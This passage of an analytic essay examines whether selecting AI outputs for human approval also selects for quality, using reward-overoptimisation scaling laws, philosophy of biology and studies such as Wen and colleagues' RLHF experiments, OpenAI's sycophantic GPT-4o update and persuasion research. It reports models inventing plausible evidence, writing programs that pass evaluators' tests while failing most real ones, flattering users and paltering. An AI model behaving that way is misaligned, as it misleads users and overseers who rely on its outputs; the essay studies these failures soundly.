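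Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so the best of 1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

In these formulas α is the initial rate of improvement and β, which earlier meant the selection pressure, is how quickly the improvement wears off. Best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = α / 2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 candidates and the formula still held that far out, the gain would be gone at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

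Bell-curve noise can't explain the fall in quality, because with such noise a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in the models they tested, suspect that error and quality were not independent.

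Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall in quality. Using a larger language model to write the answers made little difference to when it began.

The experiment measures how far a small model's approval departs from a larger model's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure any difference between what people approve of and what is good. The process view is about this second difference.

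### What later work has added

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgement of which answer was better used as a proxy for quality.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain from optimisation can't exceed

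σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit has two parts because either selection pressure or information can limit the gain. For the best of 1,000, K allows a gain of at most 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.24 that a perfect judge would achieve. Information is limited because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. They give no basis for preferring any other answer, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared.

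Once selection has used all the information in the data, stronger selection can't improve quality and may reduce it. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to increase K only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. This means extra data helps slowly. If the gain were simply proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40 per cent.

Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per question. The highest gold score followed √(log M) almost exactly with noise-free comparisons and nearly as closely with noisy ones. The judge was again a model, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds when people are the judges.

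Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human ratings as the outputs change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final score, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two.

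Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that the errors in any realistic objective are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so the plausible default is a regime in which more optimisation makes things worse. They also hold that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The 2022 curves don't refute this last claim, because Gao and colleagues predicted the peak by fitting α and β with a gold model, and a developer without a trustworthy measure of quality can't do that. The claim about the default is harder to assess, because it rests on how special the favourable conditions look and not on a count of real cases.

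### Choosing among outputs and reaching new ones

Because training changes the pool itself, it isn't obvious that results about choosing from a fixed pool still apply.

The idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse multiplies each output's old probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. An output that was impossible before training is therefore still impossible afterwards. In practice this excludes very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Suppose a peculiar text had 1 chance in 10^30. Nobody would ever find it with best-of-n. But if its βr were 69 higher than that of ordinary texts, idealised training would make it about as likely as all of them together, since e^69 is roughly 10^30.

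So whether an output is old or new matters less than whether it is common enough for someone to have checked it or so rare that nobody has ever seen it. People who observe that approval and quality largely coincide have observed this among common outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues found that hacking usually led to behaviour that was very unlikely in the original system. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so observing ordinary traffic would not have shown that high average speed could go with terrible journeys.

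Real training may also depart from the idealised formula. Suppose a model divides a fixed amount of effort between analysis, which makes a report both better and more convincing, and reassurance, which only makes it more convincing. Drafts in the original pool vary in both, and the panel's favourite will tend to be strong in both, so choosing it raises quality. Training can instead change how the model divides its effort. If reassurance gains more approval for the same effort, the model may learn to put all its effort there, and its typical report will then contain less analysis than before. This is Armstrong's competition between appeal and goodness, now taking place within the model. A perfectly flexible model trained with a KL penalty would instead reproduce the reweighted pool, but it is uncertain how closely real networks approach that ideal.

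The direct evidence is mildly reassuring. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n for the same improvement, which by itself would suggest more risk. But at equal approval, outputs from the trained model had gold scores similar to those of outputs picked from the original pool. Reinforcement learning did somewhat worse at first and then reached a higher peak. The extra danger of training comes from the stronger selection pressure it can apply.

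The 2026 results don't extend this comparison. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of training, but both tests used answers the original model had already written. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

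## Whether there is a fact about what was selected for when approval and quality coincide

Suppose the residents' panel likes every sound draft among the 1,000 bridge drafts and dislikes every flawed one. Someone who holds the process view will still say that the panel selected its favourite for approval and not for quality. But a panel that selected for quality would have liked the same drafts, so it isn't obvious what makes one description true and the other false. If nothing does, there is no fact to support the suspicion.

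Philosophers of biology have argued about the same problem in natural selection, where two traits often occur in exactly the same animals.

### Balls that are small and also green

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, describes a sorting toy in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, along with several disks whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When someone holds the toy upright and shakes it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

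The balls that fell through the holes to the bottom are all small and all green. In Sober's terms, there was *selection of* small balls and of green balls, because the balls that got through were both. But there was *selection for* smallness alone, because a ball's size got it through the holes and its colour made no difference. In biology, there is selection for a trait if the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts did better because their blood circulated, there was selection for pumping and only selection of thumping.

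Suppose someone uses the toy to collect green balls. It works perfectly with this set. If the next set has equal numbers of each colour at every size, only about a third of the balls at the bottom will be green. Anyone who knew that the toy sorts by size could have predicted this.

If a council knows that approval and quality coincide in a pool of drafts, it can trust the winning draft, whichever of the two the panel was responding to. It would need to know which one before using the same panel to judge drafts from a new source, where the two might not coincide.

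### Can selection tell two linked traits apart?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected this way of talking about nature in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. As Sober reconstructs their argument, anyone who says that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping is committed to claims about what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. Something has to make those claims true, and it could be a mind that had pumping in view or general laws about which traits selection favours. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so much on the creature and its surroundings.

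Several reviewers took *What Darwin Got Wrong* to deny that anyone can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. The update for the paperback edition calls that view preposterous. It accepts that there is a fact about which of two linked traits helps an animal survive, and that scientists can often discover it by suppressing one trait at a time. It objects that natural selection can't run experiments or look inside an animal. Selection responds only to correlations between traits and success, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with it.

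They see no such difficulty with animal breeding. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with curly tails and floppy ears, but we can ask the breeders which traits they wanted.

A panel of residents seems more like a breeder than like the Arctic, because its members can intend to select for something. If asked, they would probably say they were looking for the soundest report. But people can sincerely look for soundness and still respond mostly to a confident tone. The council would learn from their answer what they meant to select for, but it wants to know what actually got drafts approved. If the panel did respond mostly to tone, it would approve a flawed draft with the right tone despite its members' intentions.

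### The replies from causes

Sober replies that selection-for is a causal relation. To grant that pumping helped animals survive and that thumping didn't is to grant that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher argued similarly in their 2010 review of the book in *Boston Review*. If dark moths survive better because they are dark, that causal fact is enough to distinguish darkness from the traits that come with it, without any further mechanism.

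Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that this makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "caused success", then causing success can't explain why a trait was selected for, any more than being a bachelor explains being an unmarried man. Sober accepts that the two are the same and doesn't think they need to differ. He seems to be right, because biologists want to explain why a whole population now has hearts, and the fact that pumping blood kept its ancestors alive does explain that.

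Sober also thinks that there are general truths of the kind Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reject. One comes from R. A. Fisher's work on sex ratios. If a population has many more males than females, mating is random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. Fisher's model supports claims about what would happen in populations of this kind, though it doesn't provide the theory Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini want of what all adaptations have in common. The council needs even less, because it can find out what influenced this panel without a theory of what pleases readers everywhere.

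Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, quotes an earlier concession by Fodor about a version of the toy in which the round marbles are all red and only round ones fit through the holes. Fodor accepted that this device sorts by shape, because of how its mechanism works. If the mechanism is enough to determine what a toy selects for, it should be enough for a reward model, which is also a mechanism and has no intentions. There is a fact about what score a reward model would give to any altered text, even if nobody understands why, and developers can find the score by running the model on that text.

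The 2010 book concedes less, saying that we might equally well describe Sober's toy as sorting by colour, since all and only the red balls stay on top. Sober points out that one page earlier the book says colour makes no difference to what the toy does. The book also says that the user's goal decides what a device selects for, since someone sieving flour wants the smallest pieces, while someone panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that the user decides whether the balls at the top or the bottom count as the winners, but in both cases the toy has sorted them by size.

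### Does quality cause the approval?

Best-of-n always selects for approval in one sense. Raising a bad draft's score enough would make that draft win, while improving a draft without changing its score would not change the result.

But one cause can work through another. If residents like a draft because its calculations are right, then quality causes approval, and approval causes the draft to win. By Sober's definition, the process selects for both. So a process that selected an output for approval may also have selected it for quality. To rule that out, a defender of the process view has to show that something other than quality caused the approval.

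We can test this by changing one property while holding the other fixed. Biologists do this with genes that always occur together, disabling one, then the other, then both. With bridge reports, someone could lower the quality by adding a calculation error that a casual reader wouldn't notice, or change the appearance by rewriting polished prose as plain prose without altering the reasoning. The table gives invented results for two panels.

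| Version of the report | First panel approves | Second panel approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 80% | 80% |
| Flawed and polished | 76% | 30% |
| Sound and plain | 35% | 75% |
| Flawed and plain | 32% | 26% |

The first panel responds almost entirely to polish and the second almost entirely to soundness, yet their records could look much the same. Suppose half the drafts in a pool are sound, every sound draft is polished and every flawed one is plain. A draft that the first panel approves is then sound with probability 80 / (80 + 32) = 0.71, and one that the second approves is sound with probability 80 / (80 + 26) = 0.75.

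The council then switches to a language model that writes every draft in polished prose, and half the drafts are still sound. A draft approved by the first panel now has a probability of 80 / (80 + 76) = 0.51 of being sound, while one approved by the second panel still has a probability of 0.73. The panels already differed before the switch, but the old pool contained no drafts that would reveal the difference.

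### When the test has a definite answer

The test works only if someone can change one property without changing the other. Fodor asked whether evolution selected polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. In a 2007 letter to the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Tim Lewens proposed dyeing the bears green. If green bears did as well as white ones, this would be evidence that evolution selected for warm fur and that whiteness merely came with it. But the dye can't separate whiteness from camouflage, because a green bear in the snow loses both. Lewens doesn't think this is a problem, since being white is how polar bears are camouflaged.

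Blackburn (2007, *Letters*, same page) thinks we can separate even camouflage and whiteness by looking at other animals. Mountain hares and ptarmigan change colour with the seasons. Camouflage helps all these animals, while being white helps only where it camouflages them.

Approval and quality can be as closely linked as whiteness and camouflage. A clear explanation of the costs may help make a bridge report good and also be the reason residents like it. Making that report less clear would then make it worse. The council could use Blackburn's method and check how the same residents judge other reports, including some that explain the wrong costs clearly. If the residents like those just as much, clarity was winning their approval whether or not it served the reader.

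The answer also depends on what we imagine changing. Suppose the report says that two piers have corroded, and we imagine that the piers are sound while the words stay the same. The report is now wrong, but a reader who sees only the words will approve of it as before. By this test, nobody who judges by reading would ever respond to the truth about the piers, and the engineer's report would do no better than the panel's favourite.

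Imagining the whole process running again with sound piers is more informative. The engineer would have seen that they were sound and might have recommended repair. The language model never saw the piers, so it would have written the same 1,000 drafts, and the panel would have chosen differently only if the residents knew something about the state of the bridge. Two identically worded reports can therefore differ in whether they would have changed with the facts. This difference matters mainly for claims the council has to take on trust. With language models, developers can actually rerun part of the process by training the same model on correctness instead of approval.

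We can't even imagine some truths being different. It makes little sense, for example, to ask what a panel would have approved if 7 hadn't been a prime number. We can still show the panel a false statement about primes and see whether it objects, because we can tell which statements are false without relying on the panel. Many philosophers think basic moral truths are just as fixed, but it is much less clear how we would independently tell which moral statements are false.

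### Did evolution select moral beliefs for truth?

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is the closest parallel in philosophy to the argument about approval. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks, for example, that their children's survival is worth pursuing, and ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. If we had evolved to live more like social insects, we might have cared much more about the community and much less about our own survival.

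Street's target is *realism* about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. The realist has to say how evolution's influence on our values relates to these independent truths, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad. If they are unrelated, evolution could have pushed us towards the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. She compares this to setting sail for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. If they are related, the realist presumably has to say that our ancestors did better because they grasped moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation because there is a simpler one. Believing that their children mattered led people to look after them, which would have helped the children survive whether or not the belief was true.

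In Sober's terms, Street claims that there was selection for the useful effects of moral beliefs and not for their truth. She concludes that we should give up realism, not that the beliefs are false, and she prefers the view that what is valuable depends on our attitudes.

The corresponding move for the bridge would be to define a good report as one that the residents approve of, so that approval and quality always coincide. That might be acceptable for a report on the colour of the railings, but it would be absurd for one on the strength of the piers.

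### Explaining the match with a third factor

David Enoch defends realism in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010). Two things can go together without either causing the other if a third thing explains both. Enoch's third factor is that survival, or whatever evolution "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Evolution has pushed us towards beliefs that promote survival, so those beliefs will often be roughly right, even though their truth did nothing to spread them.

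Erik Wielenberg (2010), in *On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality*, uses a different third factor. Suppose that any creature with certain mental abilities has moral rights. A creature needs those same abilities to believe that it has rights, so any creature that believes this is correct, however evolution produced the abilities. Knut Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues similarly from the premise that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, since evolution has given us reasons to believe this.

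The common objection is that these replies assume what is in doubt. We would expect evolution to make us believe that survival is good whether or not it was true. In a 2008 reply to a related defence of realism by David Copp, Street called such an appeal to our own moral judgements trivially question-begging.

Third-factor theorists can answer that any defence of a basic way of forming beliefs has this feature. Scientists explain why eyesight is reliable by appealing to light, retinas and brains, which they learned about partly by looking at them. Enoch also aims only to explain the match between our beliefs and the moral truths, and he concedes that some luck remains, since evolution might have aimed at something worthless. His explanation seems to succeed on those terms. It shows that a realist's beliefs fit together without an enormous coincidence, but it gives someone who seriously doubts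 the starting premise no reason to accept it.

In the bridge case, a third factor, inspection, could also link approval and quality. Engineers who inspect a bridge can describe it in detail, which residents may like, and their recommendation is more likely to be right. Residents would then tend to approve better recommendations even if none of them could follow the calculation.

Unlike the premise that survival is good, this explanation can be checked without relying on anything in doubt. The council can check whether an inspection took place and whether detailed reports have led to better bridges in the past. It may find that the explanation held for engineers' reports but doesn't hold for the 1,000 drafts, because a language model can supply any amount of detail without an inspection. A third-factor defence of an approved output therefore depends on whether the factor affected the process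 that produced that output. If the only evidence for the factor is that the same people approve of it, Street's objection applies in full.

### When an origin should lower confidence

Street's argument assumes that learning where a belief came from can give us a reason to doubt it. Roger White examined that assumption in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010). One of his cases comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Philosophers trained at Harvard at the time mostly rejected this distinction, and Cohen suspected that he would have too if he had studied there.

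It can be uncomfortable to discover what caused one's belief, but White found it surprisingly hard to say why the cause should matter in itself. Much of the discomfort seems to come from learning that equally able people looked at the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion, and Cohen could have learned that without knowing why he held his own view. White concluded that facts about a belief's origins undermine it less than they first appear to, and that when they do matter, it is often because they come with more ordinary evidence.

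So for the council, "residents liked it" is an incomplete objection. The objector should add what their approval indicates, for instance that the residents preferred reports that played down the cost, or that a second panel of equally sensible people rejected the same draft. Either would be a reason for doubt on its own.

In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova proposes that learning about a belief's origins should lower our confidence in it to the extent that it gives us good independent reason to think we are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or judgement in question. Her earlier *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) applies a similar standard to morality. If we may not assume anything about what is good, we can't tell whether evolution led us towards it or away from it, so we have no good reason to think we are mistaken. If we may assume some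 ordinary moral truths, such as that we should care for our children, evolution seems to have led us fairly well.

Vavova's argument depends on distinguishing between lacking a good reason to think we are right and having a good reason to think we are wrong. Street's supporters may feel that the first is bad enough. Vavova replies that demanding independent support for everything would also count against perception and memory, since we can't show that those are reliable without using them. That reply is strong when an entire way of forming beliefs is in question. It is weaker as a defense of a particular bridge report, because a council can check a report in many ways that don't depend on the residents' taste.

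A councillor who finds the panel's favourite draft convincing would apply Vavova's standard by setting that impression aside and asking what else is known. Learning that a construction firm had ordered the drafts, all of them in favour of replacement, would give the councillor an independent reason to abandon the confidence the draft had produced.

If the councillor knows only that residents chose the draft, and not what their tastes are or how they were misled in the past, there is no comparable reason to think it mistaken. Whether any confidence in the draft is justified then depends on the councillor's original reasons for it. A councillor who believed the report only because it was popular had little reason to believe it, even before considering how it was selected.

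## What happened when models were selected for approval instead of correctness

AI developers can train one copy of a language model to win approval and another to give correct answers, then compare the two on questions with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison. The results seem to count against training for approval, but a later review of the paper's code casts doubt on how far they apply to ordinary training.

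### The same model trained on approval and on correctness

Wen and colleagues gave small language models two kinds of task. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Both kinds of output could be checked for correctness. Several people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

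The researchers trained the models on three stand-ins for human approval. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for those. In a pilot study, people had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set. This reward agreed with an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator did.

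Finally, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged the models' work on 250 questions of each kind. They had three minutes for an answer about a passage and ten minutes for a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
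|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The third column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first row, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

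The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model, using the full three minutes on passages from both models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Their comments suggest that before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it kept to one line of argument and invented more plausible evidence. Wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs could pass. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but it was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

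Wen and colleagues then trained the models with the answer key as the reward. This time correctness rose, so the earlier lack of progress wasn't because the models couldn't learn the tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than after training on approval. The comparison is close to an ideal test of the process view, because the starting model and the tasks were the same and only the target of selection differed.

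The control has weaknesses, though. It covered only 160 of the 250 questions. On the passages, the reward depended only on the final choice, so nothing in the training improved the model's explanations. Readers often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which may be part of why the model misled fewer people. The result for programs is stronger evidence, because there the reward applied to everything the evaluators saw. The evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

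### Doubts about the experiment, and a commercial case

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its evidence. They thought the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still think it is clear in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in practice.

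The table still records how real people reacted to those models' outputs. But if the critics are right, its figures are a poor guide to what RLHF normally does, and show what can happen when the stand-in for approval is badly flawed. The control trained on correctness shows that a better reward avoids the damage, but that would be equally true if a bug had made the first reward worse, so the control doesn't resolve the dispute.

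The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

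This happened in a product with real users, so bugs in an academic experiment can't explain it. It is weaker evidence about causes because OpenAI made several changes at once. It also shows approval failing in a way that people noticed within days, whereas Wen and colleagues worry about errors that evaluators never discover.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a subtler failure. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, up 48 per cent from before. In a marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (creating a false impression with true statements). Paltering is a problem for the content view because an evaluator could check every sentence of a report, find nothing false and still come away with the wrong idea about the bridge.

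### How much accuracy persuasion costs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of best-of-n selection. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and covered 707 political issues. Most participants talked to a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers measured participants' opinions on a 100-point scale before and after, and compared them with the opinions of people who had no such conversation.

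In some conversations, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn. A reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. With two open Llama models, this selection moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Another language model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

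Selection had less effect on commercial models such as GPT-4.5, adding 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may resemble one another more, giving the reward model less variation to select from. If so, the same best-of-12 procedure applied less selection pressure to these models.

The much larger losses of accuracy in this research came from instructing models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. These drops came from changing the instructions, so they don't measure what happens when someone picks the most persuasive of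 a dozen replies.

The false claims appear to have been a by-product of saying more, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Across the experiments, opinions moved further when a model made more claims, and the number of false ones made no clear additional difference. In Sober's terms, there was selection for the amount of information and selection of inaccuracy.

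Accuracy even improved under one form of selection for persuasion. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, and persuasion hardly changed. Many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have been learning from a more accurate source. Selecting for persuasion can thus improve accuracy if the examples come from a more accurate model.

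El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on the choices of simulated buyers, voters and readers. They told the models to remain truthful, and used GPT-4o to check for harmful content before and after training. In one sales test, the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, an increase of 57 per cent but only about five more pitches in every thousand. One pitch from the sales task described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material.

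The trained Qwen won only 50.08 per cent of its contests against the untrained version, so misrepresentation increased with almost no gain in approval. The paper's summary includes a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent of pitches.

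The most striking results came from social media, where selection for approval made one model's posts less accurate and the other's more accurate, even though the audience and the news articles were the same. After training that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent in Qwen's posts and fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent in Llama's. The audience preferred both trained models to the untrained ones.

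El and Zou repeated the tests with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. On average, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased again, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Human reviewers checked GPT-4o's labels on only 20 messages for each type of harm, too few to rule out labelling errors as large as some of these differences. There is better evidence that the simulated buyers' tastes were realistic. When real people compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, they chose the trained model's 520 times out of 925.

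### When outputs stay good but approval tells us less

Selection can also make approval less informative without making outputs much worse. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated writers competing for a high place in an AI system's rankings. A language model ranked documents by how well they answered a query. The researchers then found which of 25 measurable features, such as length or the number of headings, best distinguished the top tenth of documents. In each round, a second model rewrote about 29 per cent of the other documents to be more like the top tenth, with instructions not to change the facts. A third model scored quality from 1 to 5.

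The last column of the table gives the correlation between a document's quality and its resemblance to the current winners. Both columns compare the values at the start with those after 20 rounds.

| Subject | Average quality | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.110 → 0.063 |
| Video games | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.129 → 0.062 |
| Books | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.022 → 0.004 |
| Web | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.202 → 0.095 |
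| News | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.164 → 0.060 |
| Debate | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

The correlation fell in all six subjects, by 0.068 on average. Quality rose in one subject, barely changed in two and fell modestly in the other three. To test whether rewriting alone caused the drop in correlation, the researchers gave the writers random targets in three subjects. The correlation then rose very slightly in two and fell by 0.036 in news, where copying the winners had lowered it by 0.104. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from copying whatever ranked well.

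This could happen without any loss of quality. Suppose good reports usually have clear headings and poor ones don't. If every poor report gains clear headings, readers can no longer use headings to tell the two apart, but no report has become worse. A council that had learned to trust well-organised reports would need another sign of quality.

These correlations were weak to begin with, so they had little room to weaken. Models also did nearly all the judging, though their quality scores agreed moderately well with those of three people who rated 60 documents.

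An output can also be good and still have a trait that nobody wanted. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created an extreme case by training a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. The word appeared in 20 per cent of the model's answers with no selection, and in 60 per cent when a reward model picked the best of 16. Yet when the judge whose preferences the reward model was trained on compared pairs of answers with otherwise similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time.

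The word spread because it appeared more often in better answers. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without it about equally good, selection no longer made it more common. When answers with the word were slightly better, selection raised its frequency from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent, as the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues predicts. Nine other traits spread in the same way, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and self-preservation.

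The word "AI" still became more common under all four of the better reward models the researchers tried, even though these had no connection with the original model and preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. A perfect judge of quality would presumably have had the same effect, since the better answers did tend to contain the word. Selecting for correctness could therefore spread an unwanted trait just as easily as selecting for approval, so the experiment isn't an argument against approval in particular. Whether normal training produces such a link between quality and an unwanted trait is still an open question.

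### When both sides try to persuade

So far, the evaluator has usually heard from one side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a debate. It used difficult two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The models arguing for the answers could read the stories, but the judges couldn't.

In the one-sided version, called *consultancy*, the researchers assigned a single model an answer to argue for, and half the time that answer was wrong. The judge could ask the model questions. In a debate, two copies of a model defended opposite answers over three rounds and criticised each other's arguments. A tool marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only the marked quotations.

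| | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the arguers more persuasive, mainly with best-of-n sampling. A separate model, which had no access to the story, scored how convincing each argument would be to a judge, and the highest-scoring argument was used. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The process selected for approval in both cases, so the results suggest that such selection doesn't always make an output less trustworthy.

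Khan and colleagues suggest that selection had more room to improve consultants' arguments for wrong answers because, after RLHF, the models already argued well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones. In debates, selection helped the side with the correct answer more. That result fits the bridge calculations, in which a convincing draft remained informative when both sides had the same number of attempts.

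This is good evidence that selection for approval can help people find the truth, but within limits. The trend with persuasiveness comes from model judges. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the researchers didn't test them with increasingly persuasive debaters. The verified quotations were also essential, because without them the side with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. The debaters knew more than the judges but were not otherwise much more capable, so the result may not carry over to an AI whose reasoning its judges can't follow.

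Wen and colleagues took their passages and questions from the same collection as Khan and colleagues. Wen's evaluators had the passage in front of them for three minutes and were wrong 41 to 59 per cent of the time, while Khan's human judges never saw the story and were wrong only 12 per cent of the time in debates. The models and conditions also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the judges hearing an opposing argument. Still, access to the full text doesn't guarantee a good judgement if the reader has little time and only one side's argument.

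### From an average to one approved output

The council has a single report, while these experiments measure rates across hundreds or thousands of outputs. Moving from one to the other takes some assumptions. Suppose half of a model's answers about passages are right, and people accept 70 per cent of the right ones both before and after training. With the rates from the first row of Wen's table, the probability that an approved answer is right is

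0.70 / (0.70 + 0.41) ≈ 0.63 before training, and

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.651) ≈ 0.52 after it.

An approved answer from the trained model is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. But the chance was already 50 per cent before approval, so the evaluator's approval provides almost no evidence that the answer is right.

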